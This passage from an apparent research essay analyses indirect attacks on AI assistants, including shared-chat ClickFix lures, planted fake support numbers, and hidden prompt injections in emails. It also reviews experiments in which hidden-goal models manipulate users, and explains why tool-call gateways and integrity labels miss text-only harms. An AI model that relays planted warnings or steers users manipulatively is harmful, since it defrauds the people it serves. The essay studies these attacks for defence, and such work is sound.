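Sharing a conversation gives the attacker far more control than planting text does. Someone who plants text in an email has to accept whatever the victim's assistant produces from it, while an attacker who shares a conversation can retry in private and publish only the best result. The chance that the model repeats the harmful text (M in the chain of conditions) therefore no longer limits the attack, and the victim doesn't need to use an assistant.

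Huntress says that its case was not ClickFix, apparently because there was no fake test for human visitors. Other companies use the name for very similar attacks, and the user did paste a command as a supposed fix. These attacks continued through 2026 on other assistants:

- Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) describes advertisements that led to real shared chats on Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The chats posed as official installation guides or Apple Support pages.
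- Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows a group that used 106 web addresses in seven weeks before moving to Claude's shared chats. It counts over 2,000 victims, but these seem to be people whom the advertisements sent to malicious pages before the move, not confirmed infections.
- Cyber Security News, in *Threat Actors Exploit Claude Artifacts and Google Ads*, reports a campaign built partly around a public Claude document titled "macOS Secure Command Execution". Its figure of 15,000 is for "potential victims".

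In September 2026, attackers targeted people searching Google for ChatGPT (Palmer, 2026, *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*). They used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user can set up and publish, and named it "Plus 5.6" to make it look like an official product (Keverenge, 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*). The GPT looked credible because it was on ChatGPT's website, but it sent visitors to a separate, ordinary ClickFix page with a fake security check and a Windows command to run.

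### False support numbers in search answers

In December 2025, the security company Aurascape announced that scammers were getting assistants to recommend their phone numbers. When its researchers asked one assistant for the "official Emirates Airlines reservations number", it gave them the number of a scam call centre, and it gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways. Gizmodo, which quotes Aurascape's full report, identifies the assistant as Perplexity. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, also gave several false Emirates numbers, with instructions for booking.

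The scammers had put the numbers where assistants would find them. They uploaded documents to hacked government and university websites, and they filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and their own numbers. The documents matched the wording of questions people were likely to ask and repeated the airline's name next to the number. CYJAX found similar pages aimed at customers of the airline KLM, and an older page about the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disguised as a list of frequently asked questions.

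Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, stresses that this is "not a jailbreak". The pages don't need to contain instructions for the model, which correctly treats them as information, but the information is false. In several tests the assistant gave the correct number but still drew on pages containing scam numbers. When Gizmodo tried to reproduce the problem, Perplexity refused to give any Emirates number and recommended the airline's website. Perplexity may have fixed the problem, or its answers may just vary.

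Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of this kind, but people had already reported losing money. Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise and got a number from AI Overviews. Jacobs writes in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* that fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card within a day. The case rests on Rivlin's own account on Facebook. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also mentions victims who reported losses. Like the clerk with the invoice, these people had already decided what to do, and the assistant gave them a wrong detail.

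### Evidence from real attacks

Victims of planted instructions are much harder to find. Google said in July 2025 that it had seen no attacks using the Gemini method, but its statement didn't cover other methods. Several companies have since looked more widely.

Forcepoint reports the closest match to CloudSEK's experiment. Kumar's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* describes live ClickFix pages with hidden text meant for AI summarisers, but it doesn't give the number of pages or quote the hidden text. The one page it describes in detail, an imitation of Booking.com, used a visible fake test to get people to paste a command, which would also work on someone who wasn't using an assistant.

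Hidden text alone is also weak evidence of prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions to models. On 9 February 2026, the number of matching messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI. Spammers were putting the characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words.

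*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 researchers, documents public web pages with planted instructions meant to promote a phishing site through AI recommendations or trigger fraudulent payments. Its main example was meant to get an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement, but the researchers knew of no confirmed case of this working.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that most apparent injections were educational material about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the rest included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks and some malicious attempts. Google concluded in April 2026 that attackers had not yet used the published research "at scale". But the scan left out social media and people's email. The Gemini and Copilot demonstrations used text planted in emails, so the phishing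 emails that Barracuda had found by October 2026 are more relevant, although they show only what the senders were attempting.

Some businesses openly use a milder version. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct examples of links that open an assistant with a ready-made prompt. Such a prompt can ask for a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company's website as a trusted source. The companies were promoting themselves, but a fraudster could use the same trick to influence the assistant's later advice.

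| | Laboratory demonstration | Seen in the wild | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Gemini in Gmail, CloudSEK's web page, Gibney's invoice | Instructions on websites and in phishing emails, mostly without evidence that they worked | No confirmed case |
| Planted facts | Ahmed's forged email threads | False airline numbers in Perplexity and AI Overviews | Alex Rivlin, by his own account |
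| Attacker-made conversations | Hardly necessary, since anyone can share a conversation | ChatGPT, Grok and Claude | The Mac user in Huntress' investigation |

Part of the difference is probably real. A shared conversation works on anyone who clicks the link, while planted instructions work only if the victim uses a vulnerable assistant and asks it about the right email or page. But the victims of planted instructions would also be harder to find. Huntress started from a malware alert and traced the infection back to a search. Someone who calls a number from an email summary and reads out a password leaves no malware, and may tell the bank about the call without mentioning the summary.

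## Whether people do what the assistant tells them

Once a false warning appears in the assistant's answer, the attack depends on the user complying, which is the third condition for harm (C). There are no confirmed victims of planted instructions to study, so the evidence on compliance comes from experiments. These have tested related behaviour, such as following bad advice or choosing a product that an assistant promotes.

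Ordinary phishing gives a rough idea of how many people might comply. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites earlier research in which between about 9% and 20% of people failed simulated phishing tests, usually by clicking a link or entering a password. Fewer people might comply if the assistant told them to phone a stranger and read out a code, because that takes longer and gives them more chances to have second thoughts. But people may also be less suspicious of an assistant's answer than of an email, which could make them more likely to comply.

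### Following bad security advice

The study closest to these attacks recorded what people actually did on a computer. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 Windows users who didn't work in cybersecurity to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop, with a chatbot to help them secure it. The participants had to choose a password, configure the firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock.

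For the first three tasks, the chatbot was meant to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly swapped in a version they had trained to give harmful advice. It recommended using passwords of three or four characters, opening two network ports, running several antivirus programs at once, leaving the drive unencrypted, and turning off the screen lock or giving it a very long delay. The order of the tasks varied, so different participants got bad advice on different subjects.

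Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice they received, four followed some of it, and three followed none. With so few participants, the share of people who would follow all of it could plausibly be from about a quarter to nearly four fifths.

Some people followed advice they didn't trust. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and that person's pet. A survey that measured only trust in the chatbot would have wrongly counted both as safe.

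Prior knowledge helped people distrust bad advice that contradicted it. Five of the six people who received the bad screen-lock advice distrusted it, whereas four of six trusted the advice to install several antivirus programs. The chatbot justified the antivirus advice by claiming one program might catch what another missed, which matched what some participants already believed. A false account alert is probably more like the antivirus advice. Most people know that a work laptop should lock itself, but they can't tell from memory whether a stranger has just signed in to their email.

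Several features of the experiment probably raised compliance. Participants had written instructions to ask the chatbot and act on its advice, and they had no internet access. They also had nothing to lose, because the laptop was a simulation. On the other hand, advice to use a three-letter password is cruder than what a competent attacker would plant. The study shows that people can act against their own judgement when an assistant tells them to, but it can't be used to estimate how many would do so at home.

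### Noticing that something is wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a larger group, but they measured whether people noticed an attack and not whether they obeyed. They recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three out of nine realistic tasks, with help from an assistant that the researchers had compromised. In several tasks, the harm would come through the user's own decision:

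- A hidden note in a CV changed the assistant's ranking of job candidates.
- A poisoned source led the assistant to suggest a malicious software package to a programmer.
- A manipulated tool description made the assistant inflate the price of one travel option, which pushed the user towards a rival company.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that count, 8.6% of people who saw only a disclaimer at the start noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% of those whose work stopped for an alert when the assistant's output was suspicious. The paper reports about 100 people per group in its text but 183, 60 and 60 in its tables, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the low overall rate.

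How much this shows about compliance depends on the attack. When an assistant misreports an invoice, as in Gibney's test, a user who doesn't notice will probably just pay the wrong amount. A false security alert is meant to be noticed, and the user has to decide whether it is genuine. Someone could do badly in Li and colleagues' study and still refuse to call the number in an alert. Someone else could notice that the alert is odd and call anyway, like the participants who followed advice they distrusted.

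The participants' comments help explain why they missed so much. Several were concentrating on the task, and one said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched", and otherwise trusted the assistant. Someone who checks this way would miss a false alert at the end of an answer that begins with a true summary.

Participants who had little trust in the assistant's correctness during the tasks noticed problems 23% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. Li and colleagues interpret low trust as a protection. It could also be a result of noticing problems, since people who notice a strange recommendation are likely to trust the assistant less.

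Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. With only the disclaimer, people with advanced technical experience noticed something 6.8% of the time and everyone else 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the gap is small, so it is safer to conclude only that experts did no better. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, found something similar among people with programming and security experience. They used two methods of attack to plant vulnerabilities in code that participants got from ChatGPT. Seven of eight participants missed the flaws in one test, and ten of 13 in the other.

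### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

The largest experiments on whether a model can change what people do come from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India).

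Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the subject, this was their support for a policy, how they would split an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering.** They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and orders to use particular manipulative techniques to achieve it.
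- **Non-explicit steering.** They talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no orders to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Cards.** They turned over cards with short written arguments, most of which favoured one side, and didn't talk to a model.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it, including in a way that involved money.

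Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's behaviour separately from its effect on people. Their measure of behaviour, propensity, is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false urgency or false promises. Their measure of effect, efficacy, is how many people changed their beliefs or acted, compared with those who read the cards. A model that uses manipulative cues often could still influence fewer people than one that uses them rarely.

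They measured the rate of manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where another model judged each response. The judge flagged 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate because the judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

The table below gives the share of people who changed sides and the share who committed money. The figures for changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the side the model or cards promoted. The odds ratios compare each steering condition with the cards.

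| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios (non-explicit, explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05, 3.44 |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38, 1.52 |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83, 2.10 |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79, 1.42 |
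| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02, 1.16 |

In the finance studies, 713 of 1,144 people (62%) staked money under explicit steering, compared with 531 of 1,020 (52%) among those who read the cards. That is a difference of about ten people in every 100. The odds ratio is 1.52 (713/431 divided by 531/489), which can make the effect sound larger than it is.

The model clearly affected what people did with money only when the subject was finance, where the 95% confidence intervals were 1.28 to 1.81 for explicit steering and 1.16 to 1.63 for non-explicit steering. In policy and health, all the intervals for this outcome included 1, so those results are compatible with no effect.

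The model changed opinions more than actions. In finance, explicit steering raised the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points, but the share who staked money by only 10. An experiment that measured only beliefs might therefore overestimate how many people would pay a fraudster.

The finance result also doesn't quite measure obedience. Participants could stake a bonus of one dollar or one pound (a similarly small sum in rupees in India) on the investment plan they had just settled on, whichever fund it favoured, so someone who had resisted the model's arguments could still stake the money. The increase shows that people left the conversation more willing to back their own plan, whereas a fraudster needs them to accept a plan that someone else chose.

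More manipulation did not reliably produce more compliance. In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but the two steering conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. This correlation does not establish that frightening alerts are a poor tactic, because the model may have used fear mostly with people who were already resisting it.

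The results also varied by country, with participants in India usually differing from those in the UK and the US, which is another reason not to treat any one number from these studies as a general compliance rate. Participants who talked to a model discussed a choice they had been asked to make, which is quite unlike finding an unexpected security alert at the end of an email summary.

### Recommendations that serve a seller

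In the DeepMind studies, the researchers gave the model its hidden goal directly. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when the goal comes from outside content. The attacker provides a product and can write only the text about it. An otherwise benign assistant reads this text while helping someone choose between three options.

The planted text contains three general instructions for the assistant: to keep the provider's product at the centre of the discussion, to connect the product to whatever the assistant knows about the user, and to offer help with using it, such as a setup checklist. The provider knows nothing about the user and doesn't need to, because the assistant fills in the personal details.

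Wang and colleagues tested this on 24 kinds of task, including travel, shopping and choosing software. Each kind had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, depending on how well the product compared with its rivals, for a total of 144 task blocks. They ran each block with neutral product text and again with the full set of directions, keeping the user, the products and their order the same to isolate the effect of the provider's text.

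Six language models played the users, GPT-5 was the assistant, and no humans took part. The researchers repeated the test in three environments, software systems that give an assistant information about a user in different ways. The main outcome was authorization, meaning the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product. The table gives averages across the six simulated users, with neutral text first and the full attack second.

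| Environment | Assistant recommended the product | User accepted, if recommended | User authorized the product | Gain in authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% → 99.8% | 21.9% → about 87% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 47.5% → 95.6% | 33.5% → about 65% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% → 73.5% | 72.6% → about 80% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

The second column corresponds roughly to M, whether the model passes on the attacker's message, and the third to C, whether the user complies. In ProPerSim, the gain came mostly from M. The assistant recommended the product about twice as often, while acceptance rose only a little. In PARE, both rose sharply. The split is approximate because the assistant recommended a different selection of products under attack than it did with neutral text.

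Connecting the product to the user seems to have mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, telling the assistant to focus on the product raised the authorization rate from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to connect the product to the user raised the rate to 79.9%. When offers of help were added instead of that connection, the rate fell from 43.8% to 34.0%. In a further test, simulated users rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration for their needs, regardless of its length.

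A fraudster might exploit the same weakness by having the assistant mention a real colleague or a recent trip in a false alert. But Wang and colleagues didn't test fraud. Their target products were plausible and met the user's core requirements, though a rival was sometimes better or cheaper. Choosing one might be a slightly poor decision, whereas a user who calls a false support line could lose all the money in their bank account.

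Simulated users are also a doubtful substitute for people. In TGL with neutral text, Claude Opus 4.6 authorized the product 1.4% of the time when playing the user, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 35.4% of the time, although the assistant recommended the product about equally often to both. If models differ this much on an ordinary purchase, none of them can show how often a person would comply. Simulated users may also check more carefully than people do. They rejected every mismatched product, while some of Li and colleagues' participants stopped checking after the first few details.

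The best evidence on human shoppers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% of the time when they talked to an assistant instructed to persuade them. When researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", the rate was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the assistant was told to be subtle, its persuasion was less effective, at 40.7%, but harder to detect.

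Only 22.3% of people who faced open persuasion without a label reported any bias, although most of these people could then identify which books the assistant had promoted. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar instead of the chosen book, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

These were real choices, which are better evidence than simulated authorizations, but the books were free and a bad choice had almost no consequences. The assistant also got its goal from its own instructions rather than from planted text, though the user would see the same kind of answer either way. The study shows that an assistant can strongly influence which of several harmless options people pick. Persuading someone to take a risky action they hadn't planned is harder, and Salvi and colleagues did not test it.

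### The same alert in an email and in an answer

Permiso's claim that a false alert is more convincing in a Copilot summary than in an email rests on opinion. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti as saying that people's scepticism about emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries", but Ahmeti already knew that the alert was false. Cato Networks also offers no measurements for its claim, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *HashJack Indirect Prompt Injection Weaponizes Websites*, that HashJack works "by abusing user trust".

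No published experiment appears to have tested whether people are more likely to act on an alert in an assistant's answer than on the same alert in an email.

Two of the experiments above suggest that an assistant's involvement isn't enough by itself to sway people. In one condition, Salvi and colleagues had the assistant show sponsored books first but describe them neutrally. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, not significantly more than the 22.4% for the search page. The large increase came only when the assistant argued for the books. In the DeepMind health studies, people who talked to the model without explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read cards.

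But these comparisons don't refute Permiso's claim, which could be true of email even if assistants have no general advantage over other sources. People have no particular reason to distrust a search page for books or a set of cards about supplements, so an assistant had little suspicion to remove. They do have reasons to distrust a strange email, and a summary hides many of the clues they might use to judge it, such as the sender's address and clumsy wording.

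The opposite result is also plausible. A notice about a suspicious login makes sense as a separate email but is odd at the end of a summary of a project update, so some users might ignore it.

An experiment could settle this. Researchers would recruit people to do ordinary office work in a test mailbox with a built-in assistant, without telling them that the study was about security. Each person would receive the same project email and ask the assistant to summarise it. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

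1. The alert is at the bottom of the email, and the assistant's summary leaves it out.
2. The alert is at the top of the email, where the reader can hardly miss it, and the summary again leaves it out.
3. The alert is in the assistant's answer and is not visible in the email.

The wording and phone number would be identical for all three groups. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much more effective the attack is when it goes through the assistant. Some of that difference might arise because people don't read to the end of emails. The second group, who could hardly miss the alert in the email, helps to separate this effect from trust in the assistant. If they called much less often than people who saw the alert in the answer, the assistant's credibility would be the more likely explanation.

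Studies should measure what people do. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read phishing messages that they knew were simulated and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Their answers are useful for comparing messages, but can't show how they would react to a message they believed was real. Lit and colleagues also found that people sometimes act against their stated opinions.

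The phone number should therefore reach the researchers, who would record the call and explain the study before the caller revealed anything private. The researchers should also count people who report the alert or look up the company's real number, since either response would protect them. The same design would work for ClickFix, with a harmless command that only records that someone ran it. Much of the equipment already exists. Li and colleagues built a working mailbox that logs what users do, and Lit and colleagues recorded people's actions on a simulated Windows computer.

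The experiment would need many more participants than Lit and colleagues had. If 10% of people called the number after seeing it in the email and 15% after seeing it in the answer, the researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 in each group. A large company that already sends its staff simulated phishing emails could probably include that many people.

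## Why a gateway on tool calls does not see the effect

Researchers testing false alerts have to count the resulting phone calls to their own number, because the assistant's records don't include them. Similarly, a company's gateway can log every tool call during a real attack without recording the user action that caused the damage.

### One permitted read

Take the email that Figueroa described, which hides a false password warning in white text and has no link or attachment. Suppose it reaches an assistant whose gateway checks every tool call. When the user asks for a summary, the log might look like this (the details are invented):

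| Time | Event | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The model requests read_email for message 4471 | Allowed, because the message is in the user's own inbox |
| 09:14:03 | The tool returns the message, including the hidden text | None, because the rules cover requests and not results |
| 09:14:06 | The model returns its answer | None, because there is no tool call |

The gateway made one decision, which was to let the assistant read the message. That was correct, because the user is entitled to read the message and the assistant can't summarise it without reading it. At 09:31 the user dials the number on a mobile phone, and the log has no entry for the call. Some products put the open email straight into the model's input when the user clicks a button, so the log might not even have an entry for the read.

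*The Devil is in the Context*, a November 2026 study of how prompt injections differ, includes two planted texts. The first tells the assistant to email all the user's cloud files to an outside address and then delete the sent message. A gateway could refuse either call. The second tells the assistant to add a sentence to its final response, giving the same address as the contact for "cloud file support", and then to complete the user's task. This produces no call that a gateway could refuse, and a user who writes to that address for help may well attach the files.

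Tests that count only harmful actions can make such a case look safe. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests of Progent, one user asked for the number of appointments they had on 15 May and a summary of each. The model called a calendar tool, and the result contained planted text telling it to send a Facebook security code to a stranger. The model ignored this and listed the appointments. No attack succeeded in any of the office tasks, even without a defence. The researchers suggest that small models tend to resist injection when they only have to read and answer.

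But an attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the attacker's goal, which in this example was an action. The result doesn't show how often the same model would have repeated a false warning. A model that sticks to answering questions is less likely to send a stranger the security code, but it could still pass the attacker's message to the user in an answer.

### What "every access" covers

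Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, so it might seem to rule this attack out. But "every" refers to a particular set. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, defines that set precisely. It has a set S of subjects, the active elements of a computing system, such as running programs, and a set O of objects, the passive elements that store information, such as files. Each subject s has a domain, the objects it may use. The reference monitor enforces this rule:

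for all s in S and o in O: if s accesses o, then o is in domain(s)

For a gateway on tool calls, the set of subjects S contains the model, and the set of objects O contains whatever the model's tools can reach. The rule held at 09:14, when the model read a message it was allowed to read. It also held during the phone call at 09:31, because the person making the call is not in S and the fraudster's phone line is not in O. The harm happened even though mediation was complete and the call neither exploited a bug in the gateway nor found an unchecked route through it.

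In early work on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder used "protection" for techniques that control how executing programs access stored information, and noted that contracts or barbed wire fences might also be needed. Checking the phone call would require a monitor on the phone, which a tool gateway does not provide.

Recent designs for assistants use a similar boundary. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sets the objective that every executed call with side effects must match what the user's request authorises. Its strongest simulated attacker is a fully compromised model, which always obeys the planted text and tries every attack in a library. The design would still meet its objective if that model did nothing except write false phone numbers in its answers.

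*SPA* (2026) lists several ways an injection can compromise an assistant. The attacker can influence which tools run and in what order, get a harmful value into a sensitive call, or put an attack in a tool description. A harmful value needs no planted instruction, because the assistant may follow the user's plan exactly and still send a payment to the attacker's bank account. If the assistant makes the payment, a gateway may be able to check where the account number came from. If the assistant only reports the number and the user types it into the bank's website, the money goes to the same account without a tool call for the gateway to check.

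### What out-of-band defences guarantee

Narisetty and colleagues compare seven systems that protect assistants "out of band", where software outside the model decides which actions may run. In-band defences instead train the model to resist planted text or filter its input. The researchers favour out-of-band enforcement partly because of earlier research on twelve in-band defences. Most of the twelve had reported attack success near zero, but attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

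| System | How it controls actions | Protection against data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that can use tools | Partial |
| CaMeL | Tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags at tool calls | Yes |
| FIDES | Labels data by trust and secrecy, and checks the labels at tool calls | Yes |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool's name and arguments | Partial |
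| Conseca | Writes a policy for the task from trusted context | Partial |
| RTBAS | Labels data, partly with a model's help, and checks the labels at tool calls | Yes |
| FORGE | Checks each action against rules written in a logic language | Partial |

These systems guarantee that a forbidden action won't run, whatever the planted text leads the model to attempt, provided the policy is right and the labels are accurate. The reported results are good. Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and allowed no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop.

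None of this covers what Narisetty and colleagues call "text-to-text harms", such as a misleading summary caused by a poisoned document, or an injected instruction to the user. They expect this gap to grow as assistants write more text that people act on, and they point out that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such harms.

These systems miss the effect because their threat model covers only consequential actions and confidential data. They enforce limits on what an assistant is authorized to do, and treat harmful statements as a separate content problem. This makes engineering sense because a gateway can check an email's recipient against a contact list and get a definite answer, but has no list of permitted sentences for checking what the assistant says.

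The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which uses this out-of-band approach in its security tools for AI agents. That is a reason to discount their view that the approach is the "most promising foundation". Their account of the harms it does not cover is easier to accept, because it describes a weakness in the company's own products.

### Treating the answer as a sink

The obvious fix is to check the assistant's answer as well as its tool calls. In security engineering, a sink is a point where data leaves the system or takes effect, and where software can check the data's labels. An integrity label records how far the system trusts the data's source. A designer could make the user's screen a sink, so that the software refuses to display anything with the wrong label.

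Biba worked out the rules for such labels. His report defines sabotage as an improper modification that changes how a system behaves, and distinguishes direct from indirect attacks. For example, stabbing a person is a direct attack, while hiding poison in their food is an indirect one. To prevent indirect sabotage, the system has to know where information originally came from and what route it took.

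Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, gives a clean statement of the rules now usually called the Biba model. Write i(x) for the integrity level of x, with higher numbers for more trusted things:

- A subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Suppose there are two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. The assistant starts at 1 because it is working on the user's request, and a stranger's email is at 0. Reading the email would require 1 ≤ 0, so the assistant can't read it.

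Biba's report also has a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy, under which the assistant may read the email but loses its trusted status by doing so. Its new level is the lower of the two:

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o)) = min(1, 0) = 0

From then on, it can write only to objects at level 0. If sending email requires level 1, the gateway refuses any send_email call, which is the protection most of these systems aim for. The screen also needs a level. The assistant can display the summary only if the screen is at level 0, and then the false warning appears with it.

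Passing the text through more software doesn't raise its integrity level. Biba proved that under this policy, information can't travel through any chain of reads and writes to an object with a higher level than the one it started from. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and so is a second model's translation of that summary.

The label describes where the text came from, not whether it is true. A genuine supplier's first email and a fraudster's email have the same label, so a rule based on the label has to treat their summaries alike. Blocking both prevents the assistant from summarising most email from outside the company, and allowing both lets the attack through. Restricting the answer to a few fixed options, such as yes or no, partly solves the problem because the answer cannot then include a phone number.

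More detailed labels would also help somewhat. A label can list everyone who could have written part of the text, instead of using only two levels. A summary of emails from Ana, Ben and a stranger would then list all three, and a policy could allow only summaries whose possible authors are all known contacts to be displayed. This would stop a stranger's false alert but not one sent from a colleague's hijacked account, and it would also block the summary of a new customer's order.

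Biba's report considers two more policies that resemble what a product might do with an untrusted answer. The ring policy lets a subject read anything and makes the subject responsible for checking it. Most assistants leave their users in roughly this position. The other policy lowers the level of whatever an untrusted subject writes to. This makes bad modifications apparent, much as marking sources on the screen would, but does not prevent them. MITRE considered this policy "ill-suited" to a computer system because careless use would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level. An assistant that constantly reads email and web pages could easily end up with the same label on nearly every answer.

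### How FIDES handles the answer

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from a team at Microsoft that puts these labels into a working assistant. At each step, a program called the planner either queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes and replies to the user. Before a consequential tool call, FIDES checks whether untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. It checks nothing before the reply, because the researchers treat replies to the user as "inconsequential".

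They add that a developer who disagrees can move the check to cover all three actions. The reply already has an integrity label when it leaves the planner, which provides the information needed to block it. Narisetty and colleagues say these defences do nothing about harmful text, but that is slightly too strong for FIDES because it can identify an untrusted answer, even though its standard policies don't stop one.

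The design builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). One model can use tools but never reads outside content, while a second, quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. To summarise an email, the quarantined model writes the summary, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as $VAR2. The model with tools receives only the name. It tells the software to display $VAR2, and the software fills in the text for the user. This keeps planted text away from the model with tools but still delivers it to the user. Willison warned that an attacker could still use the answer to talk people into copying out their own data.

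An example from Costa and colleagues shows the labelling dilemma. A user asks the assistant to check reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model summarises the reviews and separately answers whether the rating is high enough. The planner looks only at the yes-or-no answer, books the room, and tells the user that it has found a brief summary of the reviews, but the reply contains a variable name instead of the summary. FIDES hides the reviews because they are untrusted, although the developer can display them if untrusted text is acceptable.

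So the user either gets a booking with no explanation or reads text that any reviewer could have influenced. Most people booking a hotel would surely want the reviews. An assistant asked to summarize an email would be useless if it replied with a variable name.

The same choice affects how Costa and colleagues count attacks. They report that FIDES with policy checks stops every injection in AgentDojo, but the benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES and 14 against a simpler planner with the same kind of checks. They examined these cases by hand and discounted each one because the policy had in fact blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only the text.

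The FIDES paper's example of an attack on text is an instruction to make the assistant say that the user should "absolutely" visit a certain place. According to the paper, FIDES doesn't protect against this because the attack neither changes the planner's actions nor leaks data. A false support number would be the same kind of attack. The perfect score is fair for the threat FIDES was designed to stop, but a buyer who read only the headline might think it covered more.

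They also warn that limiting answers to trusted text could make the assistant much less useful. In their classification of AgentDojo's tasks, all of the travel tasks and just over half of the office tasks require a model to work with text that a tool returned. Some of those tasks show the user little of that text, so blocking untrusted answers would probably disable a smaller share. But checks on tool calls alone already cut a basic planner's completion rate on office tasks from 75% to 37%. FIDES, which was designed to reduce this loss, completed 59%.

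### The user as an authorised decision-maker

Perhaps the gateway shouldn't try to cover the user's act. Users may call whomever they like, install software or pay a bill without asking an assistant's developer. Controls on the model are meant to ensure that it does only what the user wants. On this view, the user's decision is the authorisation that the system is supposed to wait for, and checking it would put the software in charge of the person. According to TechSpot, 0DIN also gave the user's role some weight, rating the Gemini attack a "moderate" risk because the user still has to act.

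This is right about who should decide, but less convincing about what the user has decided. Someone who calls the number in the summary means to call Google. They agreed to the call because the warning seemed to come from Google's own assistant, when a stranger wrote it. The attack depends on hiding who wrote the warning, which the user needs to know in order to decide. If the summary had read "the sender of this email wants you to call this number", many of the same people might have refused.

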